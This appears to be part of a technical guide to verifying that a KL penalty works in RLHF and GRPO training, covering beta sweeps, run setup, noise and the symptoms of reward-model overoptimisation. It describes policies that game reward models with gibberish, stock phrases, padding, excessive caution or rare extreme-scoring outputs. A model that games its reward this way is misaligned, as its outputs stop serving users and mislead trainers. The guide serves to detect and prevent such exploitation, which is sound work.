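The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Training can't change Z(x), and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*.

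Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model assigns each a probability of 0.5. The best policy's average reward is the probability it assigns to the response with reward 1.

| β | Average reward | KL from the reference | KL with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.6926 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
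| 10 | 0.525 | 0.00125 | 0.00124 |

At β = 0.1, a correct penalty lowers the final KL by less than 0.1 per cent, which is too little to detect in a training run. The check therefore uses a much higher β, such as 10, which makes the KL about 550 times smaller than it is without a penalty.

The last column differs because using k3 in the loss minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. This makes a β of 0.1 easier to detect. At β = 10 the two arrangements give almost the same KL, so that setting can test both.

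### How high to set β

Ten to a hundred times the intended β is a reasonable starting point, but the right value depends on the scale of the reward. If the scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best policy raises the average score by σ²/β, at a KL of σ²/(2β²). For an intended β of 0.05 and σ = 1:

| β | Gain in average score | KL per response |
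|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5 (ten times) | 2 | 2 |
| 5 (a hundred times) | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Ten times the intended value would still let the policy move 2 nats from the reference, which may be further than it gets in a short run with no penalty. A hundred times the intended value leaves it almost no room to move. But if the intended β is 0.001, as in DeepSeek-R1, a hundredfold increase gives only 0.1, and the best policy at that value is 50 nats from the reference.

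A safer rule is to set the high β to about five times the standard deviation of the reward among responses to the same prompt. In GRPO with the penalty in the loss, the usual normalisation makes that standard deviation 1, so the high β is about 5 whatever the raw scores are.

An extra run with β between the intended value and the high value makes the result more convincing. The KL should fall each time β rises, and few unrelated faults would produce that pattern.

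### Setting up the runs

All the runs should use the same starting checkpoint, seed, prompts, prompt order and learning rate at each step. If the full run lowers its learning rate gradually, the short runs should follow the first part of that schedule instead of compressing the whole schedule into fewer steps.

β can't affect anything before the first update, so the first batch of responses and scores should be the same in every run, apart from small numerical differences in generation. If the first scores differ widely, the runs differ in something besides β. A correct penalty also has no force while the two models agree, so the KL curves start together and separate later.

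How soon the runs separate depends on how fast the policy moves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the β = 0 run has a KL of 0.05 after 25 steps, you can expect about 0.2 after 50 steps and 0.8 after 100. A sensible length for a first attempt is 50 to 200 updates. The run is long enough once the KL at β = 0 is at least ten times the measurement noise and the reward has clearly risen.

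Some trainers make it hard to keep the data the same across runs. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) dropped groups of responses that all earned the same reward and sampled more prompts to fill the batch. With this filter, two policies that solve different prompts soon train on different data. Their training was also asynchronous, with responses up to four steps old, so machine timing could affect which responses entered which update. For a short comparison, it is better to turn both features off if the trainer allows it.

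If the full model takes too much compute, you can test the same code on a smaller one, but its KL values won't carry over to the full model. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than a 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

### What to compare

The KL should be measured separately, on a few hundred new responses sampled from each final checkpoint without top-k or top-p. Each response should be scored under the checkpoint that produced it and under the original reference, with the function used for the fixed text. This avoids relying on the code under test, and it is necessary with TRL's GRPO trainer, which doesn't log the KL at β = 0.

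The reward to compare is the raw score, before the code subtracts any penalty. The total reward can be lower at a high β because the code subtracts a larger penalty, even if the policy behaves exactly as it did at β = 0.

The third quantity to record is response length, which should stay close to the starting model's when β is high. If responses become much shorter while the per-token KL stays the same, the policy may be reducing the summed penalty by writing less. The sequence KL alone would then make the penalty look more effective than it is, so the comparison should also include the per-token KL.

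### Telling a difference from noise

A difference between runs with different values of β means little until you know how much runs with the same β vary. Ziegler and colleagues saw such variation between seeds. Even two runs with the same seed can give different results, because a rounding difference may change one sampled token, and every later update then uses slightly different text.

Suppose three seeds at each setting give these KL values:

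| Seed | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.02 |

The average KL is 0.67 lower at β = 0.05 than at β = 0, but the standard error of that difference is 0.76 if you treat the runs as independent. The runs don't show whether the intended β had any effect.

All three runs at β = 5 had lower KLs than all three at β = 0. If β made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in twenty, or one time in six with two seeds at each setting. But the gap is several times larger than the variation between seeds, so chance is a poor explanation. With a gap this large, a single pair of runs at zero and the high value would usually be enough, and the extra seeds could go to comparing zero with the intended value.

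| KL at β = 0 | KL at the intended β | KL at the high β | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above zero | Clearly lower | Near zero | The penalty works, and the intended β has a measurable effect |
| Well above zero | About the same | Near zero | The penalty works, but the intended β is too weak to matter in a run this short |
| Well above zero | About the same | About the same | The setting doesn't reach the objective, or k1 is in the loss, which behaved much like β = 0 in the stable runs of Shah and colleagues |
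| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | The policy has hardly moved, so the comparison shows nothing |
| Well above zero | Any value | Higher than at β = 0 | The sign is wrong, k2 or k3 is in the reward, or the high β has made training unstable |

The intended β often has no visible effect early in training, but it may matter later (after 1,000 steps rather than 100, for example) because the penalty's pull grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. You can test this by starting the runs from a late checkpoint while keeping the original reference model. The policy is then already far from the reference, so the high β should bring the KL down from its starting value, and any effect of the intended β should be easier to see.

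### What can mislead

An adaptive controller can undo the change in β, so it has to be off in every run. For example, if the high run starts at β = 5 with a KL far below the target, the controller of Ziegler and colleagues cuts β to about 0.09 within 200 updates, which is close to the intended value in the example.

A low learning rate or PPO's clipping can keep the KL low even without a penalty. Gao and colleagues describe PPO's objective as including an implicit penalty on the distance between the new policy and a recent one, which also makes the KL from the starting model grow much more slowly. If the KL barely rises in the β = 0 run, this could be mistaken for the effect of a penalty. Training every run for longer, or raising the learning rate by the same factor in each, lets the KL grow enough for a penalty's effect to show.

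A very high β can also make training unstable. In the two-response example, suppose the policy starts equal to the reference and is trained with gradient steps of size 1 on the logit of the better response. At β = 1, the KL rises smoothly and reaches 0.096 after ten steps, close to its final value of 0.111. At β = 10, the KL ends up swinging between about 0.07 and 0.13, although the best policy at that β has a KL of 0.00125.

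The swings come from overshooting. Near the reference, the penalty moves the logit back by β/4 times its displacement at each step. At β = 10 this is 2.5 times the displacement, so the policy lands on the other side of the reference, 1.5 times as far away as before. With a step size of 0.1, the same β doesn't cause swings, and the KL is about 0.001 after ten steps.

RLHF trainers usually use Adam, which limits the size of each update, so overshooting may appear only as a KL that fluctuates above zero. A high β also multiplies the very large gradients that the k3 estimator can produce on single tokens when it is used in the loss.

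If the KL is higher at the high β than at zero, repeating the high-β run with a learning rate ten times smaller can distinguish overshooting from a sign error. The run needs enough steps for the policy to move. If the policy was overshooting, it should now stay near the reference. If the penalty's sign is wrong, the KL will still climb, but more slowly.

### Reward-model overoptimisation in 2022

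Gao and colleagues compared different KL penalty coefficients in an experiment that could also measure whether the penalty improved the responses. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then used PPO to train policies against a proxy. For the KL comparison, the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters.

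The KL levelled off during training with the higher penalties but kept rising without a penalty. The coefficient was clearly being applied in the objective, so the penalty would have passed this check.

In this setting, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty. Adding a penalty therefore had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early.

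At a given KL, the penalised policies got higher proxy scores, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores, and Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments. They tested it with a single pair of model sizes and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

Plotting the KL and the reward against training steps shows the difference between runs with and without a penalty. If you plot a measure of true quality against KL instead, the runs may fall on the same curve even when the penalty works.

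Human ratings can't replace the KL measurement either. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with

gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

in which a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Two policies on opposite sides of the peak can have the same gold score at very different KLs, so equal ratings don't show that β had no effect.

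### Recent comparisons with a small β

In the TMax comparison, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. A working penalty should have both effects, but Lambert gives no figures for either, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

A short comparison can miss collapses that happen late in training. Ivison and colleagues found that their runs often collapsed after more than 300 steps. A comparison of 100 steps could have detected the lower reward, but not the milder collapses. Lambert reports that instability increased when the agent took more than ten turns and was absent below five, so a short comparison on easy tasks could also miss it.

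Other changes affected stability at least as visibly. Keeping the model's final layer in 32-bit precision reduced the mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer. In early experiments, sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 limited collapse. Ivison and colleagues changed the number of prompts in those experiments to keep the total batch size the same.

One team was surprised by how much the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the agent runs its commands, affected training. Reducing sandbox noise could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000. If one run at β = 0 collapses and one with a penalty doesn't, a sandbox fault could therefore be the cause. Attributing the collapse to β requires repeated runs at each setting.

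*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that removing the KL term easily led to collapse, while a β as small as 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests that this may be due to the kind of problem it studied.

The optimal-policy formula doesn't predict such an effect, because with rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy at β = 0.0001 is practically the same as the best policy without a penalty. But the formula describes only the policy that training should end with, and a collapse happens before training reaches it.

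If the penalty was k3 in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, the shape of k3 may explain this. For a token with a log-ratio of −10, r is about 22,000. Multiplied by a β of 0.0001, this gives the token's gradient a weight of about 2.2, as large as an ordinary advantage. The penalty would then have almost no effect on most tokens but a large effect when the policy samples a token to which it now assigns very low probability. Such samples are rare, so a short comparison of average KL could easily miss the effect. Detecting it would take several full-length runs at each β and a count of how many collapse.

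## What the outputs look like when the penalty is missing

Reading the main run's responses requires no extra training, unlike comparison runs. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on a learned reward model may write longer and longer responses, repeat itself, use the same phrases for every prompt or produce gibberish. These symptoms can also appear when the penalty is working, so they are a reason to run the direct checks but can't replace them.

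### How a policy exploits a reward model

Suppose a reward model scores any response that contains a certain stock phrase 0.1 too high, and the reference model writes the phrase in one response out of 10,000. When a sampled response contains the phrase, it scores slightly better than expected, so the update makes the phrase more likely, and later batches contain more of it. The reward model stays the same during training, so the bonus never goes away.

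The odds of the phrase rise by a factor of exp(0.1/β) under the optimal policy, so a smaller β produces a larger increase.

| β | Responses with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 per cent |
| 0.01 | 69 per cent |
| 0 | All |

At β = 0, training favors any change that raises the reward, even slightly. The outputs also lose variety, because the policy gains nothing from a second way of answering that scores slightly lower than the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this outcome as a collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

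When the KL penalty is missing, the symptom depends on the reward model's errors. The policy produces long answers if the reward model overrates length, and strings of cheerful words if it overrates those.

### Two early examples

Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a policy they trained without a KL penalty. The policy continued book excerpts, and its reward came from a classifier that judged whether a text was positive. It continued three different excerpts with the same text, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark at each end. The average score was about 8.0, so the classifier gave such text a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive.

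They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable text, in place of the KL penalty. These samples varied a little, but they were still gibberish, scored just as high and kept repeating "Love this ride". Every continuation was 24 tokens long, so a plot of response length would not have revealed the problem in either run.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used a range of KL coefficients to train policies that summarise Reddit posts. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

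The paper includes eight summaries from an over-optimised policy whose KL from the reference was 250 nats. They are long and badly spelt but still give the rough gist of each post. All eight contain the words "negatively effecting" and a triple question mark. The task called for fewer than 48 tokens. If the policy kept to that limit, its average log-ratio was above 5 nats per token, which corresponds to making a token about 180 times as likely as the reference does.

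The penalty was probably on but too weak for this policy, which came from the comparison of different coefficients. The paper doesn't say that the policy had no penalty. You can't tell from the outputs alone whether β is zero or too small.

### Turning the symptoms into numbers

Each symptom has a measure that the trainer can log.

| Symptom | What to log |
|---|---|
| Responses grow | Mean length in tokens |
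| Responses hit the length limit | Share cut off by the limit, and share that end with an end-of-text token |
| Repetition within a response | Share of four-token sequences that have already occurred in that response |
| Stock phrases | Share of responses that contain the batch's most common four-token sequence |
| Loss of variety | Average entropy of the policy's next-token distribution |
| Text that is no longer language | Average log-probability of the response under the reference model |
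| An exploited reward model | Raw reward, and a win rate from an independent judge |

In single-turn generation, the share of truncated responses and the share with an end-of-text token should add up to 1. If they don't, something else is ending responses, such as a stop string.

Repetition and stock phrases need separate functions:

```
def sequences(tokens, n=4):
    return [tuple(tokens[i:i+n]) for i in range(len(tokens) - n + 1)]

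def repeated(tokens):                       # within one response
    s = sequences(tokens)
    return 1 - len(set(s)) / len(s) if s else 0.0

def most_shared(responses):                 # across the batch
    counts = Counter()
    for tokens in responses:
        counts.update(set(sequences(tokens)))
    return max(counts.values(), default=0) / len(responses)
```

If you count only words, not punctuation, `repeated` returns 0 on the unpenalised samples from Ziegler and colleagues, because no four-word sequence occurs twice in the same continuation. `most_shared` returns 1, because every continuation is the same. On the eight over-optimised summaries, `most_shared` returns 0.875, because one four-word phrase appears in seven of them.

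*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) measures degeneration by counting distinct words and word pairs. It measures diversity with the entropy of those words and word pairs and with Self-BLEU-5, which measures how much each sample overlaps with the others in sequences of up to five words.

Entropy alone is a weak signal because it also falls when a policy learns to answer correctly and confidently, and the run with the entropy bonus produced gibberish even though its entropy target was 30 nats per continuation. A low log-probability under the reference model identifies most gibberish, but repetitive text can have a high log-probability because it becomes predictable.

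These numbers mean little without a baseline, because code and tables are naturally repetitive and some tasks need long answers. The starting model's responses to the same prompts, sampled with the same settings, provide that baseline.

The independent judge should be a model or person whose ratings did not train the reward model. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to compare the policy's responses with those of the starting model at intervals during training. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a tie as half a win. If the raw reward rises while this kind of win rate falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model.

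Judges can also be biased towards length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) sampled eight responses per prompt from a starting model, without training it further, and kept the longest. Those responses won 57 per cent of comparisons with the model's ordinary responses on technical questions, and 48 and 52 per cent on the two other datasets. Comparing responses of similar length reduces this problem.

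No set of metrics covers every way of exploiting a reward model, so someone should also read the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint. Twenty prompts are enough if the starting model's responses are printed alongside. It also helps to read the five highest-scoring responses from the latest batch, because exploitation often appears there first.

### Runs with the penalty on and off

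Singhal and colleagues tested how the KL penalty affects length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). In one experiment they replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Another experiment used ordinary reward models and tripled the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. The table gives the average response length in tokens.

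| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 167 | 248 | 163 |
| Length reward, with KL penalty | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Reward model, coefficient 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward model, coefficient 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |

With the length reward, removing the penalty made responses much longer on WebGPT and RLCD. On RLCD they overshot the target length, where a 163-token response earns a reward of 0.64 and a 98-token one earns 0.82, so the reward alone doesn't explain the extra length. Without the penalty, responses beat the starting model's in only 51 per cent of comparisons on RLCD, against 64 per cent with it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty steers the policy away from repetitive filler, but they didn't test this directly.

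On Stack, the penalty barely changed response length, probably because the starting model's responses were already near the limit. The share of truncated responses would be more informative there. With a reward model, the higher coefficient nearly halved the length on WebGPT but had no clear effect on RLCD.

Miao and colleagues used PPO to train four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with and without a KL penalty, and measured quality by GPT-4 win rate. The win rate fell markedly late in training without the penalty and held up with it, although the gains were then limited.

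The paper also compares each final model with one trained by its own method, EPPO, which penalises a change in the activity of the network's last layer. For the Llama 3 model, these are the scores against EPPO, counting a tie as half a win:

| Test set | Starting model | PPO without KL penalty | PPO with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 18.5% | 15.5% | 26% |
| Harmless dialogue | 21% | 16% | 37.5% |
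| AlpacaFarm instructions | 26% | 22% | 34.5% |
| Reddit summaries | 14% | 23.5% | 30.5% |

PPO without the penalty did worse than its starting model on the three dialogue and instruction sets but better on summaries, so a missing penalty doesn't always make a model worse by the end of a run. The comparison is indirect, because the evaluation compared each of the three models with EPPO rather than with the other two.

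The exploiting responses in these runs were well-formed but padded, excessively cautious or less relevant to the question. None of the repetition measures would detect caution. A length penalty wouldn't either, so it didn't fully solve the problem. To find such responses, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of known exploits and asked it to check each response against them. Its verdicts agreed with human ones more than 95 per cent of the time.

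### Other reasons for longer responses

WebGPT responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens with the KL penalty on. Singhal and colleagues traced this mainly to the reward model, whose scores correlated with length at 0.72. They sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, only 2 per cent of the gain in reward came from higher scores within groups, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The rest came from longer responses.

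You can look for the same bias before training by scoring the starting model's responses and averaging the scores by length. If longer responses to the same prompt score much higher, a working penalty will slow the growth in response length but won't necessarily stop it.

GRPO's loss can make responses longer because the original formula divides by response length, which penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may explain some of the growth in length that people had attributed to better reasoning, and finds the same bias in many open-source PPO implementations. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a related method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained on correct ones alone.

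The size of this effect is disputed. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), it is small in GRPO because correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. Its direction also depends on accuracy, since correct answers push towards shorter responses. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, attributes the bias to a loss that gives every token equal weight, which it says favours long responses. Switching normalisations may therefore replace one bias with another.

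Reward rules can also make outputs longer. In an early version of *Ring-Zero*'s setup, length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat. Requiring an end-of-text token straight after the final closing tag stopped the policy from adding garbage at the end. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports a run in which the final answers grew quickly but the reasoning before them did not. A length penalty in the reward corrected this. Logging reasoning length and answer length separately would reveal this pattern, which is not visible in the total length.

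On reasoning tasks, developers may want longer responses. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, notes that the KL term significantly restricted length growth in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a coefficient of 0.0001 gave better results on mathematics than 0.001, and that response length tracked performance.

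Extra length doesn't always help. *Ring-Zero* compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and found that the higher limit nearly doubled the average length but added little reward. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained translation models with GRPO and β = 0. Response length fell at first, then fluctuated and drifted upwards, but much of the improvement in quality came before step 400, when responses had not yet grown much.

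Runs with verifiable rewards often stay readable without a KL penalty, so fluent outputs don't show that the penalty is on.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A working penalty can also fail to prevent exploitation if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential function as they get larger. For any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy can reach the target within the limit while being no more useful than the starting model.

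The proof works by giving a little more probability to a few extreme responses. Suppose that, for the reference model, the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more. With the small probability α = 0.01 and the reference probability q = 10⁻⁹, the KL is

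α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats

At β = 0.05, the penalty is less than 0.01. With scores above a million, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. If the scores were normally distributed, a gain of ten standard deviations would require at least 50 nats.

In this example 99 per cent of the responses are normal, so mean length, repetition and even the KL curve would look healthy. The signs would be a mean reward far above the median and a few extreme scores, which is another reason to read the highest-scoring responses.

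So far this cause is more hypothetical than observed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

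They also think it more likely that, in ordinary training with a fixed β, reward and KL would both become very large. Limiting rewards to a fixed range rules out the heavy-tailed case. But even with light-tailed errors, their guarantee of a good outcome requires the errors to be independent of true quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

### What to check after seeing a symptom

Visible symptoms tend to appear late. In both Stiennon's and Miao's experiments, quality could improve before it declined, so a run with no penalty may look better than a penalised one when someone first reads its outputs. By the time the text has degenerated, the run may already have used most of its compute.

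When a symptom appears, the quickest check is to read the resolved β and see whether the logged totals add up. If both are correct, the table lists possible next tests.

| Symptom | Causes other than a missing penalty | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Responses grow | The reward model favours length | Average the scores of the starting model's responses by length |
| Wrong answers grow faster than correct ones | The loss divides by response length | On the same prompts, repeat a short run with a constant divisor |
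| Responses and accuracy grow together | The task rewards longer reasoning | Measure accuracy at several token limits |
| More responses hit the limit | The limit is too low, or the mask leaves out the end-of-text token | Generate again with a higher limit, and decode the tokens that the mask keeps |
| Repetition or gibberish | k3 in the reward, or updates that are too large | Train on the penalty alone, then repeat with a lower learning rate |
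| Stock phrases or little variety | β is too small, or the sampling temperature is too low | Compare short runs at several values of β, and sample the starting model with the same settings |
| Raw reward rises while the judge's win rate falls | β is too small for the reward model, or its errors are heavy-tailed | Compare the mean, median and largest rewards, then repeat with rewards clipped to a fixed range |
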